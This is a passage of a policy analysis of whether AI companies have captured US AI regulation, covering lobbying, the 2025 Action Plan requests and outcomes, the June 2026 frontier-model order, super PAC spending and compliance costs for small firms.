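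The institute also argues that earlier government safety work gave the industry too large a role, citing as one example the AI Safety Institute's work on testing with Anthropic and Scale AI. It contends that officials' attention to catastrophic risks brought them closer to the companies and distracted them from harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination by automated systems. The Trump administration then presented support for the industry as the alternative to regulating it.

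OpenAI's defense at the time was that it preferred federal rules to state ones. That defense is less convincing because when OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March 2025, it offered only voluntary cooperation in return.

This history is good evidence that the companies' support for regulation was weak, but not that they caused the change in federal policy. The institute writes that the consensus on safety rules broke down as political power shifted toward deregulation. If so, the companies were partly following the politicians. The institute also notes that the Trump administration kept up antitrust cases against Google and Meta, which a captured government would have had reason to drop. However, it thinks the cases were meant more to punish censorship than to limit the companies' power over AI.

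### The best defense of the officials

Trump's officials can say that they kept his promise, since the 2024 Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's order on AI. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters approved is less likely to count as capture than an agency quietly weakening a law. Critics can answer that few people based their vote on AI policy and that technology investors helped pay for the campaign. Even so, a Republican president who disliked regulation and his predecessor would probably have revoked the order without the industry's help.

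People outside the industry have also argued for light regulation of AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) reviews how legislators have responded to new technology since the printing press and argues that they usually overreact. He would rely on general rules against fraud and injury, partly because he distrusts big technology companies and expects them to shape any law written specifically for them.

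The government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 are further evidence against the claim that the industry has captured AI policy. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that executives considered this improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. An adviser to several large developers said the companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard for clear rules might bring export controls on their products. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump had always aimed for American dominance in AI, and pointed to faster permits and the order against state laws.

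AI companies can get their way on some issues without capturing the whole government, and companies that are afraid to lobby have not captured all of it. Their interests also often differ. The restrictions on Anthropic's models came after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Few consumer groups could reach a cabinet member so easily. Companies also have a stronger reason to stay close to a government that hands out favors and penalties case by case.

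The evidence of industry influence is stronger for some decisions than for others. The Trump administration lifted its 2025 ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person. A general dislike of regulation does not explain why the administration imposed the ban and then lifted it. Officials said trade talks with China played a part, so Huang's lobbying may not have been decisive.

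The best-documented case is the June 2026 order on frontier models. After industry executives and Sacks objected to the draft, Trump cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. Given the timing, the companies probably caused that change. Whether it hurt the public depends on how long officials need to test a model and prepare defenses against it, and the government has published nothing that shows how long that takes.

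## The argument that safety rules protect big companies

David Sacks, whom critics accuse of steering AI policy in the industry's favor, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was Trump's chief adviser on AI. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He and others think large developers spread fear of AI so that governments will adopt costly safety rules that these developers could afford to follow but start-ups and the makers of open models could not.

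Vice President JD Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris that February. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in 2023, writing in a passage quoted by The Decoder that big AI companies must not be allowed to form a government-protected cartel "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk". Someone can accept his claim that the rules would create a cartel and still reject his claim that the risks are not real.

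### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen based his account of AI politics on the economist Bruce Yandle's explanation of why some regulations last. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported it for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Yandle thinks a regulation is especially likely to last when it has both kinds of supporter, even if the two groups do not cooperate.

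In Andreessen's version, which Fortune (2023) described, the law is Prohibition and the bootleggers are organized criminals. In the case of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe the technology could destroy the world, and the bootleggers are those who would profit from regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called the fear itself a "moral panic". The R Street Institute, which also applies the theory to AI, is more polite about safety advocates. It accepts that many are sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture anyone.

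The theory explains how honest people can end up supporting a rule that mainly helps a few companies. It does not identify which rules those are, because nearly every safety rule makes money for someone. For example, a ban on lead paint is a good idea even though it helps companies that make other paint.

### How a safety rule could shut out rivals

Licensing is the most direct way to exclude competitors, because a new company cannot start until an official approves it. Existing companies can help write the criteria and may hold licenses before a newcomer applies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, refers to the licensing of airports, drugs and power plants. Such systems do not always keep newcomers out, since small biotech companies develop many new drugs. But approval takes time and money that established companies can spare more easily.

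Even without licensing, a rule can favor large companies if complying costs about the same for everyone. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The large developer gains if the business it takes from weakened competitors is worth more than the $5 million.

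The R Street Institute argues that intense competition gives AI developers a strong motive to seek rules that protect them. It cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Big companies also already have lobbyists, while founders who have not yet started their companies have none. This explains well why a developer might want protection, but it is what Carpenter and Moss would call evidence of motive, and it does not show that any developer sought protection.

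Rules on misuse can hurt open models in particular, because their developers often cannot monitor how people use them. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, often with little computing power, as Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

But some open developers are big companies, such as Meta, which released its Llama models openly. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes large companies asking for special treatment of open models. Google told the European Union that the AI Act should not cover open-source software, and the final law exempted much of that software. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California for open-source exceptions in SB 1047. Because "open-source" has no settled definition for AI, a big company can claim such an exemption without disclosing much about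 how it built its model.

Lawmakers can also base rules on what the leading companies already do. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says of regulation that incumbents are "often its authors", because legislators lack expertise and ask the companies for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required large developers to publish one, so they had less to change than a company without one. But a legislature that only wanted a cheap, workable rule would also copy existing practice.

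Yandle himself worries more about close cooperation between companies and regulators than about strict rules. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he criticizes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies explore new products with regulators and advisers, because companies may learn what their competitors are developing. He thinks traditional regulation, despite its own problems, would leave developers freer to compete. His objection therefore applies at least as well to some voluntary arrangements, including the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing models, as to a published statute.

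### The calls for licensing in 2023

The main evidence that large developers want rules that protect them comes from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed an agency that would license AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

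Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing. He compared it to a driver's license, which a reckless driver can lose. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was "too important not to regulate", but Google recommended regulation by many agencies and did not join the call for a single licensing body.

Yandle thought a license could give OpenAI a lasting advantage, because the company would help set the standards for everyone else. He left open whether Altman was sincere. Altman had told the senators that licensing should cover only models above a certain level of capability, and that new laws should not stop innovation by small companies or in open models. These limits would have protected most start-ups, but not one trying to build a model as good as OpenAI's, the kind of competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear.

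Most of these companies turned against licensing, which we wouldn't expect if they wanted it as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that AI companies had also said state rules would hamper the technology, and that many people saw the proposed ten-year moratorium on those rules as a win for the industry.

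Sacks's side can answer that a company that wants rules for its rivals but not for itself would oppose a bill like SB 1047, which covered only very large models and would have burdened OpenAI but almost no start-ups. But the same reasoning weakens the theory for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also put most of their duties on large developers. If big companies dislike laws of this kind, the laws probably don't protect them.

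A simpler explanation for the change may be that asking for regulation carried little risk for Altman and Smith in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law, and it made their companies look responsible. A year later California had a bill with real penalties, and OpenAI had to consider what the bill would cost the company.

### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Anthropic fits Sacks's theory better than OpenAI does, because it did support binding rules. It opposed the 2025 moratorium and endorsed SB 53.

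Sacks was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

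Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement disputing what he called "inaccurate claims" and quoted Vance to support his case. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

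The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Gizmodo noted that Sacks had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Because people on both sides had money at stake, what the rules require is better evidence of whether they protect big companies than what either side says.

Sacks was wrong that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation. The R Street Institute counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in a single year, far more than one company could have inspired. Colorado's law concerned discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. SB 1047, the strictest frontier safety bill to reach a governor, passed California's legislature after Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it only lukewarm approval.

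SB 53 also seems unlikely to protect Anthropic from start-ups, because smaller developers are exempt from most of the law, while Anthropic has to obey all of it. But the law could help Anthropic against other large developers. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023 and told customers then that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". It therefore had little to change to comply with a law requiring such policies, while a large rival with weaker practices would have had more work to do. Businesses may also prefer to buy from a company with a reputation for caution.

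So Anthropic probably had some commercial interest in the law, but a smaller and different one than Sacks described. Openly disagreeing with the White House was also unlikely to win the company favors.

### Academic versions of the argument

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, gives a more careful version of the warning. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for it because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies dominate. Captured rules could entrench those companies and create unfair barriers for smaller developers. In the surveys Metcalf cites, between 62% and 79% of respondents support regulation, so a company seeking a protective rule would find many sincere supporters.

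This is a stronger reason to design safety rules carefully than to have none, because the same conditions also help companies weaken or block rules. Officials who depend on a few developers for technical advice can be misled into adopting rules that favor those developers or into rejecting rules that would restrain them.

Yew and Judge share Sacks's suspicion of safety talk but think companies use it to avoid regulation. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described two ways to reduce the burden of law. A company can avoid an existing law, for example by training on synthetic data and arguing that privacy rules do not cover it, or it can influence future law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety practices such as testing models can also influence future law, because a company that regulates itself in public gives legislators less reason to step in. They compare this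 to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a larger one.

Their best example is that companies rely on safety tests themselves but apparently consider them too immature to put into law. The leading developers' safety frameworks use tests to determine when a model needs stronger protections, and OpenAI describes its tests as "science-backed". Yet OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Amodei cited the same immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he commented on SB 1047.

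These positions can be consistent, because a company can change a flawed test in a week, while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. But a company could make this argument forever unless it said what would count as mature enough. Anthropic eventually supported a law, SB 53, which avoided part of the problem by requiring developers to publish their methods without prescribing any particular test.

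Yew and Judge also worry that government testing will reassure the public without informing it. Britain's AI Security Institute often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them. Much of the money for outside research also comes from the industry. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can affect regulation, not that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. This makes their argument easier to defend, but it does not establish how much regulation the companies avoided.

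### Private regulators as an alternative

Ball accepted that frontier AI needs some oversight but thought a central agency would be too slow and too easy to capture. He proposed that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, nobody could sue it under tort law, the law of civil injuries, when a customer misused its model. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

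Clark had proposed something similar with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), while he worked at OpenAI. Private regulators would compete for developers' business, and the government would oversee the regulators. The paper is evidence that Clark is sincere, because he was thinking about how to regulate AI before OpenAI had a commercial product to protect.

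Supporters expect competition among regulators to make regulatory capture harder, because a company would have to influence many regulators instead of one. *Both eyes open* (2023) makes this case but acknowledges that it does not model or solve the problem of capture. The people qualified to regulate AI would still come from the companies, and a developer racing to be first could offer a regulator more than the government does.

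Competition can also make regulators lenient. The R Street Institute cites credit-rating agencies as a success of private oversight. Yew and Judge cite the same agencies as a warning, because the banks that sold bonds also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball included safeguards against regulators competing to be lenient, but any system in which developers choose their own examiner will need strong ones.

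Ball's proposal, too, could give big companies an advantage. A start-up that could not afford the optional certification could still enter the market, but it would face lawsuits from which its certified competitors would be immune.

### Motives, thresholds and real dangers

Size thresholds are the most practical reply to the fear that safety rules will crush small companies, and California and New York both use them. Ball objects that a threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more companies every year, because methods improve and computing gets cheaper. In a few years, a start-up may be able to train a model that only giants can train today. This is a serious flaw in a rule that uses computing power alone, as Biden's did. The states largely fix it by adding a revenue test, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue can afford to write a safety plan.

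Even if a company would profit from a rule, its leaders may not be lying about the danger. Altman and Clark could believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that regulation would suit their companies. People find it easy to believe things that are good for business, so outsiders should check such beliefs carefully, but the profit does not prove them false.

People's motives also don't determine whether the danger is real. A company that sells nicotine gum has an interest in telling people that smoking kills, and smoking does kill. Events in 2026 weakened the "incorrect claims" part of Andreessen's argument. Platformer reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and officials who had dismissed such worries began asking to see new models early. This supports the companies' warnings about hacking but does little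 to confirm their warnings about extinction.

Both accusations of capture can be correct, because they can apply to different companies. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and opposes most rules on developers, while Anthropic supports some rules that it already follows. Both can also apply to a single company, since a large developer has reason to oppose a law that binds only itself and to support one that its competitors would find harder to obey. Anyone judging a proposal can therefore ask who would pay for it, whether its supporters already comply, and whether smaller rivals are exempt. A general license with no size threshold would look suspicious on all three counts if the leading developers asked for it.

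The White House's 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models imposes no duty on developers, so it gives the public little protection. It may also favor the companies that have read its unpublished rules, because a start-up building an advanced closed model would have to guess what officials expect.

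## How much of what the companies wanted they received

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). The leading AI companies' replies record what they wanted before the government acted, so comparing them with later policy is a reasonable first test of the claim that the industry steers it. The comparison covers only what companies were willing to ask for in public.

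### What they asked for in March 2025

OpenAI (2025) offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws on frontier model security, such as California's SB 1047. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would run the voluntary program as a single "front door" to government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and would check foreign models for back doors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. It also wanted loans and tax credits for data centers, and a faster security approval process for AI tools sold to federal agencies, since approval took 12 to 18 months.

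Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for preemption too, along with new power lines, research funding, easier ways to challenge patents granted in error, and help with hiring foreign experts. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Google as saying that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

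Meta wrote mostly about open models. It warned that export controls on them would take the United States out of the race with China, and it asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models and complained about differing state rules.

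Microsoft focused less on removing rules. In the summary that Axios (2025) saw, the company wanted faster permits, a stronger electricity grid, access to data, and support for NIST. It also backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the government's computing program for researchers permanent by law.

Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI models and leave states to police harmful conduct. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that reporting requirements hurt start-ups most, because some have no lawyer on staff. The firm also proposed a national institute that would give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and tools for testing models.

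Anthropic (2025) differed most from the others. It did not ask for preemption. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its own ability to test models, and require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. It also wanted tighter chip controls. Biden's diffusion rule let buyers in most countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought this limit encouraged smuggling. Its electricity proposal was as ambitious as any of the others, with 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

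### Requests and results

The table lists the companies' main requests and their status in early December 2026. "Granted" means the government did roughly what the company asked, even if the benefits have been slow to arrive. "Partly granted" means officials did some of what the company asked, or backed the request without changing the law.

| Request | Who asked | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
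| Faster permits and more power for data centers | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Granted | Trump ordered faster reviews and opened federal land, but the program had produced no finished data center by August 2026 |
| Faster federal buying of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | Granted | Officials negotiated government-wide deals, including one for Meta's open models |
| One federal office for voluntary testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Granted | The AI Safety Institute became CAISI and kept its testing agreements |
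| No export controls on open models | Meta | Granted | The government dropped its rule on exporting model weights, which had covered only closed models |
| A looser diffusion rule for chips | Google, OpenAI | Granted | The Commerce Department abandoned the whole rule in May 2025 |
| A tighter diffusion rule for chips | Anthropic | Refused | The same decision |
| No sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Refused | Trump halted sales for three months, then allowed them, and later allowed a stronger chip |
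| A federal override of state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly granted | Trump ordered lawsuits and funding threats, but Congress passed no statute |
| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | Partly granted | The White House asked Congress to limit state penalties for customers' misuse of models, but no law followed |
| A clear right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly granted | Trump supported the companies' view and left the question to the courts |
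| Public computing power for researchers or start-ups | Google, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly granted | A federal program served over 600 academic teams, but a planned market for computing power had not opened by August 2026 |
| A common standard for what developers disclose | Anthropic | Refused | The White House's 2026 proposal to Congress contained none |
| Easier immigration for AI experts | Google | Refused | Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in September 2025 |
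| Easier challenges to weak patents | Google | Refused | The patent office rejected more such challenges and proposed new limits on them |

Counting the rows would be misleading because the requests differ so much in importance. A federal override of state safety laws would be worth far more to OpenAI than a patent procedure is to Google. It is fairly clear, though, that the companies did best on requests that nearly all of them shared and that agencies could carry out alone. When they needed Congress, they got White House support but no law. The lack of a law is a serious gap for preemption, because OpenAI had written that only Congress could deliver it, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

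Chip exports are the most informative case because the companies wanted opposite things, so the government could not satisfy them all. Anthropic wanted the diffusion rule tightened. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries, but move more countries into the top tier and remove the limits on how many chips they could buy. Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. OpenAI also suggested extending the controls on China to chips needed to run models on a large scale, a description that fits the H20. Trump eventually adopted a more permissive policy than either OpenAI or Anthropic had proposed. That policy mainly benefited Nvidia, which sells the chips.

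Less than three months after OpenAI asked for a "front door", Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed AI Safety Institute much the same jobs that OpenAI had proposed, including the search for back doors in foreign models. Such an unusually specific match is better evidence of influence than shared support for data centers, though OpenAI may have heard what officials were planning and proposed it back to them. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said at the time that the administration had been "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

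Some requests failed because they conflicted with Trump's higher priorities. Google wanted foreign engineers, but Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration and did not change his position. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, asked the administration to settle antitrust cases against major AI investors, including the one over Google's search engine. The government kept pursuing its cases against Google and Meta.

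Companies also received things they had not visibly requested. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft stood to gain when the Action Plan directed the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden. Neither Axios nor PYMNTS lists such a review among Microsoft's requests. The company may have asked for it in private, or may have benefited without asking.

### The order that Trump postponed

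The lobbying over the executive order on frontier models is better documented. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that on 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing hours before it was due. The draft already made compliance voluntary.

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order. They reportedly succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's chief AI adviser in late March, called Trump that Thursday, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied the story on X, writing that he still did not know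 what the order said and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. The evidence is therefore stronger for Sacks's involvement than for Musk's.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source with a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". This is probably true, but it does not explain the timing, because Trump disliked regulation just as much the day before, when the White House still expected executives at the ceremony. What changed was that Sacks and some people in the industry discussed the order with him. Trump's views would have made him easy to persuade, so both explanations can be right. However, all these accounts come from anonymous sources, and people who talk to reporters about a political victory may exaggerate their part in it. The Axios source was also hardly neutral, and dismissed the order as "just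 something doomers wanted".

The companies disagreed about the draft order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor's source, and Fortune reported that Anthropic also favored voluntary vetting. Both had let the government test their models since 2024, so the order would have changed less for them than for a company without such an agreement. Two of the three developers at the center of the plan therefore wanted the order, so the industry as a whole did not stop it.

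Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. Politico called the cut in early access from 90 days to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The order's opponents won a limited victory. Axios' source said Sacks "hated" the order, yet Trump signed a version that kept the early access program. The opponents had delayed the order by twelve days and cut 60 days from a review that companies could decline anyway. If they had fully controlled the president's AI policy, they would presumably have stopped the program.

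This episode comes closer than anything in the table to showing cause and effect. Identifiable people objected to a draft, and within two weeks officials revised it toward what they wanted. It is still unclear which objection led to which edit. Officials could have decided for their own reasons that 30 days was enough, or offered a shorter period so that more companies would volunteer. The White House has published neither the successive drafts nor the comments on them.

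### Lobbying and election money

Companies must report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. Meta reported spending about $26 million in 2025, up from $24 million the year before, but that total also covers lobbying on other issues, such as children's safety and privacy. The specialist AI developers spend far less, though their spending has grown quickly. OpenAI's rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's from about $700,000 to a little over $3 million.

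These figures do not predict which companies got what they wanted. Anthropic spent about as much as OpenAI in 2025 and still lost on every request in the table that it made alone. A company may spend more because it is losing, since it has more reason to hire lobbyists when it expects trouble from the government. The totals also leave out some of the most effective contacts. A telephone call from a former adviser whom the president trusts costs nothing and would probably not appear in any filing.

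Much larger sums go into elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates from both parties, and the first candidate it named as an opponent was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta created its own groups for state elections, including one for California, and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026.

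Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Critics who see safety rules as a way to protect big companies can point to this gift, since it helps elect people who would pass such rules. But Leading the Future began with five times as much, so most of the known money went to the side that wants fewer state rules.

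A super PAC's record of wins is poor evidence of its influence. A group can improve that record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, and a group that backs both parties will have allies in Congress whoever takes control. A super PAC may also influence politicians it never opposes, if they avoid sponsoring an AI bill after seeing what happened to someone who did. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether legislators in competitive districts became less willing to sponsor AI bills after the super PACs appeared. Overall, the November elections gave control of Congress to the party that had opposed the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously.

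### Failed bills and punished companies

The strongest evidence that the companies have not fully captured the government comes from Congress. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, through the defense bill, failed five months later. The companies had openly asked for preemption, the president supported it, and his party controlled both chambers. The companies lost partly because Republican governors and senators had their own reasons to protect state laws. But these defeats are weak evidence about the White House, which kept pressing for preemption after each one.

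The administration has also punished or restricted leading companies. It labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and in June 2026 it used export controls to force the company's newest models off the market. The Defense Department signed agreements with several of Anthropic's rivals, but it seems unlikely that those rivals had captured the government and turned it against Anthropic, because the export controls followed a warning from the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

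By the end of that month the companies' wishes had changed. A senior executive complained to Politico of "a de facto European-style licensing regime", The Next Web reported. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and described a coordinated effort to get one from Washington, by executive order or statute. Congress has not passed such a statute, and the framework the White House completed in August is still secret, so the companies have received at most part of this request too.

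Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, blamed the improvised restrictions on officials' earlier dismissal of the risks, which had left the government unprepared and without expert staff. If Khan is right, the companies that lobbied for a hands-off government helped create the unpredictable one they later complained about. That would mean they judged poorly, but it would not show that they lacked influence, since an industry can come to regret a policy it lobbied for and got.

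### Why a match does not prove influence

When a company got what it asked for, it may have persuaded officials, they may have already agreed with it, or it may have worked out what they wanted and asked for that.

The March 2025 submissions contain much evidence that companies tailored their requests to the administration. The White House had already said that the plan should prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". OpenAI opened by quoting Trump's executive order and endorsed "the solutions already proposed by this Administration" for financing data centers. Google cited Vice President JD Vance on its first page. Anthropic commended Trump's efforts on energy and presented its safety proposals as national security measures, which Platformer compared to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Companies that ask for what the government already favors will later find that it granted much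 of what they requested.

When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission, and repeated the company's requests for strict export controls and transparency standards. Few people would take this overlap as evidence that Anthropic had captured the Trump administration.

The idea for the 2025 moratorium is hard to trace to its source. In March of that year TechNet, a technology lobbying group, asked the government to consider "a moratorium on state legislation" about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. Two months later House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium. The timing and wording are consistent with TechNet's influence. However, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium in 2024, and the House version was much broader than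 TechNet's, with no national standard to follow it. Legislators could have taken the idea from either, or from someone else.

The study of public comments by Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than most other groups. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The study covered ten federal agencies and only those proposals and requests that had led to some official response. It excluded copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages.

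Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and more than three times as much law. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which a company sends a fairly informal comment and its association makes the legal case. If so, anyone who reads only the companies' own submissions will miss part of the industry's effort. TechNet's request for a moratorium, for example, was blunter than what OpenAI or Google wrote under their own names.

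Tran and colleagues also tested whether businesses cite their own research more than other groups do, as earlier work had found in the food industry. About half of business comments cited something the company itself had produced, but this was not reliably different from other groups. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 produced 55% of the self-citations, and ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the papers had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison includes only 117 citations by businesses, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further work.

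None of this measures influence directly. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals never became rules. The research they cite on other subjects is mixed. Some studies found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, the comment changed nothing in the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often discuss comments that they reject, partly to protect themselves in court.

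The decisions in the table mostly bypassed this process. Trump acted through executive orders, export licenses and instructions to agencies. An agency that proposes a regulation usually has to publish a draft and answer objections to it, but the law does not require the president to do either for an executive order. Policy made by order therefore leaves much less evidence about who shaped it.

Better evidence would show officials changing course because of a company. For the May 2026 order, this would require dated drafts, the edits each company or adviser requested, a record of who called Trump and when, and testimony from the aides who rewrote the text. The case for influence would be very strong if an aide cut the review to 30 days on the afternoon of Sacks's call, but it would fail if officials had already planned that cut before anyone from the industry complained. Researchers could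 also compare similar requests from companies with different access to the White House, or check whether policy moved when a company gained or lost that access.

Some of this may become public. Under the Presidential Records Act, anyone can request White House records starting five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump is 2034 at the earliest. Congress can act sooner, because from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the companies' emails and call Sacks as a witness, though the White House could fight any demand for the president's communications.

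## What safety rules cost small firms and the national lead

Supporters of light regulation say that safety rules hurt start-ups more than large companies and could make the United States lose its lead over China. Evidence can partly settle both claims, whatever the motives of the people who make them. But the best measurements are of other kinds of regulation, such as privacy law, and most estimates of what AI rules cost rely on assumptions about company spending rather than records of it.

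### Regulation and company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory tasks. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% greater than in the smallest firms and 18% greater than in the largest. If compliance cost every company the same amount, the smallest firms would have the highest share.

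The study, described in a Cato Institute research brief of the same title, combined descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with a government wage survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly one defines it. Small firms spent less because many rules exempt them, and large firms saved money by giving the work to specialists. The study does not separately measure the initial cost of learning the rules and setting up a system, which may be what deters people from starting a company. It also leaves out the benefits of regulation.

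For AI, this suggests that a size threshold can protect start-ups, but that the companies just above it will then feel the rule most.

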